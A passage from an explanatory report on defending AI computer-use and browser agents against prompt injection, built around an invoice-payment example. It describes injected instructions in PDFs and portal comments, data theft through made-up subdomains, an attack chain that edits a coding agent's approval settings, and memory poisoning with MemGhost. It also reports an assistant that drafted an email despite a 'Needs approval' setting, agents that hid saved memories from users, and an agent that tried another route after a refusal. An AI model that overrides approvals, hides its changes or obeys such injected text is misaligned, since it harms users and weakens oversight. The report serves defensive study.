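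Secure-CUA needed hidden content in only a fifth of its steps. It made an average of 11 queries per task, and 47.6 per cent of them were for free text. Choudhary and colleagues argue that UCM would struggle with such tasks because its agent can't receive free text, but they did not test it. Chow and colleagues tested UCM on 154 GitLab tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It completed 75.3 per cent, against 64.9 per cent for an undefended browser agent. However, UCM was allowed four times as many steps, and GitLab may suit it, since most of Secure-CUA's queries there with Claude and Gemini were for numbers, choices or yes-or-no answers. On the forum and the shop's administration pages, most queries were for free text, so Choudhary and colleagues' argument is stronger for those sites.

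### What the evaluation leaves open

None of the 6,000 runs included an attacker. Choudhary and colleagues reason that the design blocks unauthorised influence if its assumptions hold, so they tested only whether the agent can still do its job. But an attack test can find software errors and gaps in the labels. The system relies on an extension to mask a changing page, an interpreter to enforce the program's limits and a runtime to recognise inserted text when it reappears. A mistake in any of these could let untrusted text through.

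The labels are the most likely source of such a gap. The researchers wrote them by hand, with 18 entries for the forum, 24 for the shop, 66 for GitLab and 123 for the shop's administration pages. On the administration pages, customers' names and addresses, search terms and product descriptions can contain text from strangers. If the entries miss one field, its contents reach both the actuator and the grounding model, and the theorem no longer applies.

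The tests covered only websites. Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a further limit in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*. An agent may be able to reach the same result without the graphical interface. For example, it might share a code repository through a dialog box or a terminal command. They describe Secure-CUA as complementary to their own work, because Secure-CUA protects the choice of an action on the screen, while their system checks the resulting change where the application makes it. An agent with both a browser and a terminal needs protection on both, since masks in the browser don't cover a stranger's text in the terminal's output.

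## What stops a page from granting permission for an action?

Secure-CUA limits what an agent may take from a page, but the model that writes its small programs can still write an unwise one, such as one that pays an account Mira never approved. A check on each proposed action can stop that payment. The check allows an action only if the user's request and the policy permit it, and nothing a stranger wrote may affect the result.

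### The requirement

The rule about untrusted content requires that the set of permitted actions, *A*(*R*, *P*), depend on the request *R* and the policy *P* but not on the content *c*. A runtime applies it to one proposed action *a* at a time. It may also consult records *s* that strangers cannot edit, such as Mira's supplier list and the payments the agent has already made. For every action *a*, and for any two contents *c* and *c*′, the requirement is then

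Permit(*a*, *R*, *P*, *s*, *c*) = Permit(*a*, *R*, *P*, *s*, *c*′).

A runtime that executes every proposal would satisfy this equation, because its decisions do not depend on the content or anything else. The set of permitted actions must therefore also contain only actions that *R* and *P* authorise.

A runtime can safely let untrusted content reduce the set of actions a request permits, as long as the content can never add to that set. For example, if the total on an invoice doesn't match the purchase order, the runtime may block a payment that the request would otherwise permit. At worst, a stranger who controls the content can then cause a refusal.

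The user's later answers belong to *R*. If the runtime pauses an action to ask for confirmation and Mira agrees, she has extended her own request. The runtime must also make sure that *R* comes from her and not from other software. In BragJack, a proof of concept that the consulting firm Ankura (2026) summarised in September, a malicious browser extension sent complete prompts to AI assistants in five products through the channel reserved for trusted instructions.

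### Why a signed-in agent is a confused deputy

When a user logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The site accepts any request that carries the cookie and cannot distinguish an agent's requests from a person's. An agent in the user's browser therefore has what security engineers call ambient authority, meaning it can do anything the user can do on every site where the user is logged in, whether or not the task requires it.

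Letting a page direct a signed-in agent creates the confused deputy problem, which David C compared with prompt injection. Norm Hardy, a programmer, named the problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place for his output, and the compiler overwrote it. Similarly, a page can name a target for a signed-in agent, which may then act on it using permission the page doesn't have.

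If the runtime has no check of its own, the only check is the model's judgement about what the user wanted. The model makes that judgement after reading *c*, so permission depends on *c*, which the requirement rules out.

In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) analyse an attack of this kind on OpenAI's Operator. A user asked the agent to investigate a bug report on GitHub. The report, which anyone could have written, contained instructions to look up the user's private e-mail address on the forum Hacker News and send it to the attacker's site. The agent could read the address because the user was logged in to Hacker News. When Meng and colleagues forbade a different agent, Browser Use, to navigate to Hacker News, it got there by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

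Cross-site request forgery is an older, similar problem. A malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site, which accepts it because the browser attaches the visitor's cookie. Web developers responded by putting a secret value in their sites' forms and rejecting requests without it. That defence does not work against a hijacked agent, because the agent opens and submits the site's real form, which contains the secret value.

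Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* draws the same comparison and sorts the places where an agent's data can be into four trust zones:

- the chat, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state
- the outside company's servers that run the model
- the websites the user visits, each a zone of its own
- the rest of the internet, including attackers' pages and files

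An attack moves data across these borders. A stranger's text enters the chat, the agent fetches private data from a logged-in site into the same chat, and a request then carries the data out. In a fourth kind of crossing, the agent uses what is in the chat to change something on a logged-in site. Trail of Bits found all four kinds in the products it tested, which it did not name because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. Lists of approved addresses gave little protection. The engineers leaked data by having the agent look up a made-up subdomain of an approved site, with the stolen word in the subdomain's name.

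### What seven agentic browsers allow

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested whether the same-origin policy, the browser's barrier between websites, still holds when an agent can read and act across sites. In January and February 2026, they gave seven products the same test pages and questions. They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, which lets it operate pages itself.

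| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads hidden password fields | Types text when the user asks | Types text when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | After permission | After permission |
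| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The last column comes from a mild test, in which the user told the agent to do what the page instructed. Claude, Comet and Gemini refused because of rules in their models, and a better-written injection might get past those rules. Firefox is safer by design because its agent receives only the text that the browser puts into a summary request and can't type anywhere.

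Roesner and Kohlbrenner used Atlas in Agent Mode to steal text across sites. An outer page obtained the text of a frame from a different site, and an embedded frame obtained the text of the page around it. The second is more worrying, because an advertisement is an embedded frame and the page around it may be the user's inbox. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the same preconditions for the attack, but the researchers found no working injection for them and did not look hard for one. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack.

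The researchers conclude that in such products the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection, and they recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now. These products change quickly, so some entries in the table may be out of date, but the comparison still shows that vendors had not agreed on which sites an agent may read together.

### Limits on sites, and a model that checks

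Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent. The runtime would list every origin whose content has entered the chat, counting each file as a separate origin. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. If it contains one origin, the agent may contact only that origin. If it contains two or more, the agent may send no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model. In Mira's task, the portal and the downloaded invoice would be two origins, so the agent could never go on to the bank. The rule is sound but forbids most tasks that involve two websites.

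Google's design for Chrome is looser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two sets of origins for each task, one that the agent may read and one where it may also click and type. Before the agent visits a new site, a gating function that receives no web content decides whether the site is relevant to the task. For Mira's task, it would admit the portal and the bank but should refuse her webmail. A separate check allows addresses generated by the model only if they are known and public, which should stop leaks through made-up subdomains.

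Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act. That may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found a few weeks later that Gemini still read frames from other sites. They also point out that Google does not explain how the gating function determines what is relevant, or how well it withstands malicious input.

A list of allowed sites cannot distinguish between two actions on the same site. Mira's bank has to be on the list, but she could pay either the supplier or a forger there. Chrome therefore adds the User Alignment Critic, a second model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal and approves or rejects it. The critic sees only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so text on a page cannot reach it directly.

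The metadata determines how much the critic can catch. If it states only that the agent wants to press "Confirm" at the bank, the critic has no account number to check. If it includes text from the page, such as a button's label, a stranger may have written part of the critic's input. The critic is also a model that can make mistakes, and Parker gives no error rates. Google Cloud, describing the same system to businesses, claims that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly". Parker's more modest claim, that the layers together make attacks difficult and costly, is easier to believe.

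### Rules on web requests

The critic has to interpret an action from a description. Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, avoids this by checking the requests the browser sends. It is a Chrome extension that holds each request until a rule allows it. On most sites, a click takes effect through a request to the site's server, and the request, unlike the click's coordinates, has a fixed meaning. On GitLab, for example, every way of adding an access key through the page sends the same type of request to the same address.

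The rules depend on an "agent sitemap", a file in which a website's developers list its security-relevant requests and name what each one does. On Amazon, one address pattern means "view cart" and another "place order". The developers, or someone they trust, then write policies that allow a named action, deny it, or allow it under a condition such as a maximum price. When the user states a task, a language model that receives only the task and the list of policies selects the smallest set of policies that is enough for the task. It chose correctly more than 94 per cent of the time. The user reviews the selection in a dialog, and the permissions then stay fixed until the user changes them. Page content does not affect the decision, so the design comes close to the formal requirement.

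Such rules have to be precise. A rule that allows purchases under 50 dollars also allows two purchases of 49 dollars each, so ceLLMate can count requests and block any after the first. Amazon's order request doesn't contain the total, so the extension reads it from the checkout page beforehand and makes the agent wait until earlier changes have taken effect. Otherwise the agent could raise the quantity and place the order before the displayed total updated.

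According to Meng and colleagues, ceLLMate blocks the attacks in the WASP benchmark and slows the browser by 7 to 15 per cent. It has several gaps:

- If a site's list omits a request, the agent keeps the power it has today. The researchers wrote a list of 51 functions for GitLab by hand, and few sites have any list.
- It doesn't track why the agent makes a request. If the task allows comments on GitLab, a stranger can still influence what the agent writes there and which bug report it comments on.
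- It rejects vague requests. "Purchase a coffee maker" fails because it names no shop.
- It assumes that no other extension interferes with the traffic, and that the agent cannot change browser settings, open local files or use developer tools.

### What an operating system can block

An operating-system sandbox runs the agent under a separate account or on a virtual machine and allows it only certain folders, programs and network addresses. These limits also apply to every program the agent starts, so a terminal command can't get around them. Because the checks run outside the agent, it can't open a forbidden folder even if the model follows instructions injected by a page.

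However, the sandbox has almost no information about what an agent does on a website. Traffic to a bank is encrypted, so the operating system can detect which server the agent contacts but not whether it is reading a balance or sending money. Meng and colleagues add that blocking at this level can affect unrelated programs on the same computer.

Restricting an agent to a folder also does not restrict it to its task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, several participants described agents that did more than expected without leaving the permitted workspace. One participant refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the participant could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. A runtime should therefore record a refusal as a ban on the effect, such as deleting the file, and not only on the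 command.

The table applies the four checks to unauthorised actions that Mira's agent might propose. The entries follow from how the designs work and are not test results.

| Proposed action | Limits on sites | Checking model | Rules on web requests | Operating-system sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Mira's webmail | Block it | Probably rejects it | Block it | Blocks it only if the mail server is off limits |
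| Pay a new account at the right bank | Allow it | Can object only if it receives the account number | Block it if a rule compares the recipient | Allows it |
| Pay the right account twice | Allow it | Can object only if it knows of the earlier payment | Block it if a rule counts payments | Allows it |
| Send a local file by terminal command | Allow it | Can object only if it also receives commands | Allow it | Blocks it if the folder or address is off limits |

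The only reliable way to catch the two wrong payments is a rule on the request, which the bank or a third party must already have written. Most sites have no such rules, so agents usually rely on the user to catch a bad action.

### What a confirmation has to show

A confirmation is useful if the user can compare the action with what she wanted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary, such as "Send an email to" a named address with a named attachment. It also recommends buttons to approve, reject or modify the action, a pause if nobody answers, and a panel showing the agent's reasons. If the model writes the summary or the reasons after reading the page, both can repeat a stranger's claim. A dialog that reads "Pay the supplier (new account approved by finance director)" would present the portal comment's claim to Mira as if the agent had verified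 it.

The runtime should use ordinary code to build the approval dialog from the parameters of the action it will execute. For a function such as `send_email`, the parameters are the arguments. For a click, the runtime needs the web request behind the button, which a system like ceLLMate can hold while the user decides. If the request identifies the recipient only by an internal number, the runtime has to look up the name in records that the page cannot edit. After approval, it must send exactly that request. If the amount or recipient has changed in the meantime, it must ask again.

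A prompt asking the user to approve a command should show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The paper criticizes such prompts for showing the command instead of its effect on files. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that prompts should show whether the user can undo the result, with stronger warnings if not. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used prompts that described the action without recommending approval, which is sensible because the recommendation could come from a hijacked model.

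The answer must also come from the user. An agent that controls the whole desktop could click "Approve" in its own dialog, so the dialog has to appear somewhere the agent cannot click, such as the user's phone. Software can also forge approvals. Lee, Keum and colleagues found in *Site Isolation is Dead* that two agentic browsers and seven extensions did not verify where user prompts came from. A page that had taken over its renderer process could send the agent prompts as if they came from the user. A runtime that accepted approvals over the same unverified channel would have the same flaw.

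### How often people approve without reading

Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite studies from as early as 2007 that found people do not reliably notice warnings and become less careful when prompts are frequent. The same happens with people who use agents. In 80 of the 290 reports about files, the user had turned on a mode that approves everything, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

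Counts of complaints don't measure how often users approve requests, and even an exact approval rate would be hard to interpret. A user who approves 99 of 100 prompts is doing the right thing if those 99 were harmless. The useful figure is the share of harmful requests that users approve. The RedTeamCUA tests of Operator covered only a user who catches every harmful request and one who approves them all, while real users fall somewhere in between. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the wish to keep moving. A system that learns from past approvals could wrongly treat any of these as trust.

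Commercial products offer few options between constantly asking for approval and never asking. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five products in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked users to approve every action that its permission settings covered. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave users no way to approve or deny actions and opened Gmail without asking.

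Claude had a "Needs approval" setting, yet it once created an e-mail draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, and a draft does little harm. But when a model infers permission, it is again the model that decides whether the user agreed, and any text it has read from a stranger can affect that decision. None of the 21 proposals combined little effort for the user, formally defined policies and enforcement by fixed code.

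### Approving an action or approving the data

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent from Microsoft researchers that prompts the user less often by changing what they approve. Prudentia builds on Fides, which hides untrusted results behind variable names. Every piece of data is labelled trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both counts as untrusted. The agent may take a consequential action without asking only if everything its planner has read is trusted. This is stricter than the requirement at the start of the section. Once the planner had read the portal's comments, even a payment to the right account would need approval, because a comment might have influenced the decision to pay.

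Suppose a colleague emails the user a list of ten tasks, each of which needs a consequential action. If the planner reads the email as untrusted text, the user has to approve all ten actions separately. If the user instead reads the email and endorses it as trusted, the agent can complete all ten tasks after that single approval. If the rest of the task involves no consequential action, Prudentia can read the text without asking for approval.

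Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than other designs with the same guarantees, and it completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than Fides when no approvals were available. On WASP, where no task requires the agent to plan around untrusted text, Prudentia needed no approvals. The researchers measured this without attacks and assumed that the user approves every request, so the results show how much attention Prudentia saves but not whether people judge a text as well as they judge an action.

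Endorsing an e-mail has a wider effect than approving a single payment, because it authorises whatever the agent later does in response to that e-mail, including following an instruction hidden in white text. Trail of Bits suggests showing users the exact text that the model will receive, which would reveal the hidden instruction, but expects people to accept long documents without reading them. Endorsement therefore suits a short list from a known colleague, but approving the action is safer when a supplier's PDF leads to a payment that the bank may not be able to reverse. Similarly, Kolluri and colleagues' Prudentia doesn't let users release private data for general use, because whether that is appropriate depends on each recipient.

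### The finance director's approval

Mira's request and the company's policy set her agent's permissions before it opens the portal. The agent may download the March invoice and propose one payment of 2,480 euros to the supplier's account on file, but Mira has to confirm the payment. The comment about a new bank account does not change these permissions, even if it is true.

Suppose the comment persuades the model, and the agent enters the new account number at the bank. The runtime holds the payment request and compares the recipient with the supplier record. They differ, so it refuses the payment and tells Mira why:

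- **Proposed payment:** 2,480 euros to an account ending in 7731
- **Account on file for this supplier:** ending in 0417
- **Where the new number came from:** a comment on the supplier's portal, not verified
- **Result:** payment not sent

Ordinary code fills in every line from the request, the supplier record and the agent's log, and no line includes the claim about the director. The message has no "Approve" button. Changing a supplier's bank details is a separate action that Mira did not request. Company policy specifies who may make that change, and the agent is not one of them.

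Mira can then check the claim by calling the supplier on a number the company already had, not one from the comment, and by asking the director in person or on his usual line. Finance departments did this long before agents existed, because fraudsters have long sent false notices of new bank details. If the change is genuine, an authorized colleague updates the record, and the agent can propose the payment again. The supplier gets its money a day later than if the agent had believed the comment.

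## What stops content from changing the agent's rules or its memory?

The runtime blocked the payment to the account ending in 7731 because it checked the payment against a policy and a supplier record that the comment's author could not edit. An attacker who can't get an action past the rules may try to change the rules instead, and the damage from that lasts longer.

A stranger's text might lead an agent to make one payment outside *A*(*R*, *P*), the set of actions that the request and the policy permit. That payment breaks a rule, but the same policy still applies to the next request. If the text instead changes the policy from *P* to *P*′, the runtime will check every later request against *P*′, including requests unrelated to the page. If the hidden line in Mira's PDF entered the policy, it would exempt payments under 5,000 euros to any of her suppliers from confirmation. Comparing the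 agent's log with its rules would not reveal these later payments, because they would comply with the rules in force.

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares the difference to that between reflected and stored cross-site scripting. A reflected script runs only when a victim's request carries it to the site, whereas the site saves a stored script and serves it to later visitors. Content can be stored in an agent as text presented as policy, as a file the agent treats as configuration, or as a note the agent saves and later reads as its own.

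### Text that claims to be policy

Untrusted text can compete with any rule in the model's input, so the policy has to be outside that input, where ordinary code reads it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for agents that work through named tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each allowing or forbidding calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. Before each call, a program applies the forbidding rules and then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches none. When it blocks a call, it can end the run, return an error to the model or ask the user.

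Mira's company could write its requirement as a rule that forbids every direct call to the payment tool and refers the call to her. The hidden line cannot affect this check, which covers only the tool's name and arguments. In Progent, fixed rules like this one take priority over task-specific rules, so a task's policy cannot allow a call that the company has forbidden.

This protection fails if an agent can edit the file that holds the policy. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes an attack in which a developer asks Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to review a proposed change to a project. One message in the change imitates the markup that Claude Code uses for its instruction files, and the agent follows it by adding a line to a source file. That line activates Aider, a second coding agent on the same computer, which edits Claude Code's settings so that a shell command no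 longer needs approval.

The injected text did not change the rules directly, but it reached a program that could change them. Policy files therefore need to be stored where no agent can write to them, including agents they don't govern. An operating-system sandbox can enforce this by making the settings folder read-only.

### Rules that change during a task

A company can set some rules in advance, but others depend on the user's request. Progent has a language model write the initial policy for each task from that request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything else. In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the initial policy alone cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 2.5 per cent.

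Some tasks need permissions that nobody can foresee. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that e-mail. The list calls for posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs to read more mail and write to Slack. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Like Alice's list, this instruction reaches the agent as text returned by a tool, and following it would also need a new permission.

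Progent handles updates in steps:

1. A model decides whether the policy might need changing. It receives the request, the tools and the agent's latest call, but not the result of that call.
2. If so, a model drafts a new policy *P*′ with the result in view, so a stranger's text can influence the draft.
3. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, looks for a call that *P*′ allows and the current policy *P* does not.
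4. If no such call exists, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise, somebody has to approve it.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. Each automatic update from *P* to *P*′ satisfies *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), so a series of them cannot add a call to the set. An attacker who controls the draft can make the agent fail, but cannot gain a new permission without approval. The agent also cannot finish Alice's list unless someone approves an expansion.

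Tightening is also only as safe as the policy it starts from. If Mira's first policy allowed payments to any account, an update based on a forged invoice could restrict payments to the forger's account. The solver would accept this change because the old policy already allowed that payment. Prismata's labels can only lose privilege as the runtime moves inwards through a page, so they likewise depend on a sound decision at the outer level.

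Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut attack success to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, another collection of attacks on tool-using agents. In these runs, the system automatically approved every expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee about shrinking permissions did not apply and the low rates depended on the model drafting sensible policies. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of policy updates expanded permissions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

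*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results might loosen Progent's rules during an update. The solver check addresses this for silent changes, but it does not protect a user who approves every change they are shown. Shi and colleagues state that Progent does not cover graphical interfaces. They suggest restricting clicks to certain regions of the screen, but this would not distinguish a correct payment from a wrong one made with the same button. A computer-use agent would need rules on the web requests its clicks send.

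### Instruction files in a downloaded repository

Programmers often give coding agents instructions in a project file, such as how to run the tests or name variables. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md when a session starts, and OpenAI's Codex does the same with AGENTS.md. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) distinguishes these files, which the surrounding program adds as system context, from a README or source code that the agent reads while working. If a repository downloaded from a stranger contains such an instruction file, the agent starts with the stranger's text in its privileged system context.

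There are good reasons to treat such a file as configuration. The people who maintain a project know how to build it, and the user would otherwise have to explain the same conventions in every session. The file is plain text that anyone can inspect, and version control records who changed it. In a team's own repository, the instructions come from colleagues the user already trusts with the code.

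These reasons assume that the user or people she trusts wrote the file. Gadgil and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the file's text comes from elsewhere, which is increasingly common because developers copy one another's instruction files from public repositories. Downloading code also doesn't mean adopting its author's rules. A user may want to inspect a suspicious program because she doesn't trust whoever wrote it.

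The user's request can give a file some authority. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) includes tests in which the user tells a computer-use agent to follow a project's README step by step, and the project contains malicious directives. Such a request permits ordinary installation steps, but not actions such as uploading the user's private keys. An instruction file from a stranger should have no more authority than this.

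Coding agents mostly treat the files as configuration, and attacks through them have had uneven success. According to *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), the AIShellJack test framework planted 314 malicious instructions in the rules files of coding editors. Success rates ranged from 41 per cent for attempts to stay on the system to 84 per cent for data theft. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) found much less effect when the files encouraged agents to leave out security checks. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with two open models, on 36 programming tasks. The malicious files changed the share of secure solutions by between −8 and +6 percentage points, without a consistent pattern. Each task accounts for almost three points, so the study is too small to rule out a moderate effect. Some agents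 flagged the file as an attack but still wrote vulnerable code.

A runtime could treat the instruction file in a new repository as data until the user has read and adopted it, and ask again whenever an update changes the text. Visual Studio Code already asks whether the user trusts a folder's authors before automatically running code from it. Many people will click "yes" without reading, so adopting a file should not widen the agent's permissions.

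Users can accidentally widen an agent's permissions when they approve an action. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class* (2025) tested Claude Code with a malicious skill. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The user asked for an edit to a presentation and chose "allow action and do not ask again" when Claude Code asked for permission. The skill then uploaded the presentation without another prompt, usually under the approval the user had already given. A "do not ask again" button changes the agent's rules, so the dialog should show which later actions it covers, and the permission should lapse when the script changes.

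### How a note loses its source

Many agents save notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat their preferences. If the agent has read a stranger's text, some of it may end up in these notes. *MemoryDojo* (2026) models this as a sequence of sessions in which the attacker alters only one observation. The session in which the agent reads that observation may look harmless, but the agent carries out the attacker's goal in a later one. A test that ended before the later session would record the attack as a failure.

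Web text loses the record of its source in stages as an agent processes it. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes how the security firm Forcepoint demonstrated this with a travel assistant. A browser tool downloaded a page, and a program extracted all its text, including a passage hidden from human readers. The model could then no longer tell the hidden passage from the rest. The assistant saved the passage as a useful fact and later recommended the attacker's fake travel company.

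A summary removes even more. "The supplier's PDF contains a line saying that payments under 5,000 euros need no confirmation" is an accurate note. If the model shortens it to "Payments under 5,000 euros need no confirmation", it turns a claim in the PDF into a rule. In the next session, this sentence appears among the agent's own notes, perhaps beside a preference Mira really stated.

Summarising does not reliably filter out attacks either. Some memory systems save only what a model selects as worth keeping, and *MemPoison* (2026) presents text designed to survive that selection. The attack reached success rates of up to 95 per cent and still worked when a defence paraphrased the text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds structural weaknesses in the model, the prompt and the surrounding system, and concludes that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect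 against memory poisoning.

### One e-mail, one false memory

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 20 July 2026) lists poisoned memory among four ways research teams had broken AI agents within about ten days. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the method published the same month, presents MemGhost, a program that writes an e-mail to plant a false memory in a personal assistant. The attacker can send only one message and gets no feedback, so the researchers trained MemGhost beforehand against their own imitation of such an assistant.

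The researchers wrote 108 cases and used 52 for training and 56 for testing. In each case, the agent processed an inbox on a real mail server that contained ordinary e-mails and one malicious one. A question in a new session then tested whether the false memory affected the agent. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the memory, gave the user no sign of it and acted on it later. One planted "fact" was that the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to 10,000 dollars, according to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026).

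| Agent | Full attack, agent checks mail in the background | Full attack, user asks for a summary | Full attack, user also asks what the agent did | Memory saved in that last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% | 67.9% |
| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% | 33.9% |
| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% | 94.6% |

Three published defences did not stop e-mails from planting false memories in agents. The detector DataSentinel missed 92 per cent of the e-mails, Meta-SecAlign still saved the false memory in 49 per cent of cases, and a system that audits the agent's steps missed 93 per cent of attacks on OpenClaw and 40 per cent on the Claude agent. The tests assumed that the e-mail had already reached the inbox, so they did not include spam filters. The agents read mail through tools, not on a screen, and there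 are newer models than those tested.

Gadgil and colleagues, by contrast, found it difficult to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own instruction files with outside text, although instructions already in those files could influence the agents and persist across sessions. Simple handwritten attacks also failed completely against GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 in the MemGhost tests, so the training of the MemGhost attack explains much of the difference between the two findings. In addition, a personal assistant routinely records facts from e-mails, whereas a coding agent seldom has a reason to rewrite its instructions.

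*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported in November that experts did not think attackers were using memory poisoning widely. However, the delay between the poisoning and its effect would make such attacks hard to notice. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks, some of which rewrote an agent's policy. Attacks that waited for a trigger or changed the agent gradually could pass checks of individual steps.

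### Labels, masked history and review

The remedy for a lost label is to have the runtime, not the model, attach it, by the rule that Choudhary and colleagues apply within a task: whatever derives from untrusted content stays untrusted. For a saved note *m*, with trusted content at 1 and untrusted content at 0, this means

label(*m*) = min(label(*x*₁), …, label(*x*ₙ)),

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are all the pieces of text the model had in its input when it wrote the note. Rewording cannot raise the result. If the label also records the source, the runtime can later delete every note that came from a malicious PDF.

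Under this formula, once the agent has read one web page, all its notes from that session count as untrusted, including "Mira prefers invoices sorted by date". If the next session loads them all, a stranger could again influence everything the agent does. A runtime can limit this by saving what the user typed directly to a separate store, and by keeping the other notes behind placeholders until a task needs them.

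Masking can also keep untrusted text out of the agent's notes. If the model writes them from a history that the runtime builds from masked observations, as in Secure-CUA, it sees no hidden line that it could summarise. The notes can still contain checked values, such as an invoice total that arrived as a number. Choudhary and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the history. An agent that can edit its memory with an ordinary file tool after reading raw pages would break this assumption.

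Reviewing memories before they are saved catches some of what the labels and masks miss. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the user confirm sensitive changes to memory and that the system log them. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, Forcepoint proposes scoring each new memory for risk, giving extra weight to payment instructions, and holding contradictions for the user to settle. Mira would then not have to approve every note about her preferred date format.

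The MemGhost results show why the notification should not come from the model. When the user asked what the agent had done, the full attack on OpenClaw almost always failed, but the agent had still saved the false memory in two-thirds of cases. With Sonnet 4.5, the replies concealed the change a quarter of the time. Ordinary code can detect that a memory file is about to change and show the user the exact text and its source before saving it, even during background tasks, when the agent may send no message.

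### The line about 5,000 euros

The hidden line in Mira's PDF cannot change the company's fixed rule, because the program that applies the rule does not read the PDF. If the company used a system that updates policies during a task, the line might lead the model to propose an exemption for small payments. The solver would class this change as an expansion after finding a payment, such as this one for 2,480 euros, that only the new policy allows without Mira's approval. The company should forbid that expansion outright instead of asking Mira about it in the middle of a task. If the line instead led the model to propose a second approval for payments over 1,000 euros, the change would pass the solver's check, and at worst the supplier would wait longer for its money.

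Suppose the agent still saves "Payments under 5,000 euros need no confirmation" as a note. In April, a new session starts with an invoice for 1,900 euros. The agent reads the note and proposes to pay at once. The payment waits for Mira, as the March one did, because the note doesn't change the rule in the runtime's code. A label on the note would show that it came from the supplier's PDF, and a review in March would have let Mira delete it.

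The fixed rule gives less protection against other false notes. Forcepoint's examples include fake support contacts. Mira checks a new bank account by calling the supplier, so if she asks her agent for the phone number and it answers from a poisoned note, she may reach the forger, who will confirm the new account. The number has to come from the company's supplier record, which the agent can read but not change.

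## Which credentials may an agent use, and what if a page offers one?

Mira's agent has to sign in to the supplier's portal and the bank, so it needs credentials, which prove to a site whose account it is using. A credential can be a password, a one-time code, a cookie from an earlier login, or a token, which is a string of characters that a site issues to a program in place of a password.

Untrusted content can get the agent to reveal one of Mira's credentials or enter it on the wrong site, which lets a stranger into her account. It can also get the agent to use a planted credential, which puts the agent in a stranger's account. A filter that watches for outgoing passwords would miss the planted credential because the agent isn't sending any of Mira's passwords.

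Let *K*(*R*, *P*) be the set of accounts that the request *R* and the policy *P* allow the agent to use, and let site(*k*) be the site to which account *k* belongs. Safe use of credentials then requires two conditions, whatever the page contains:

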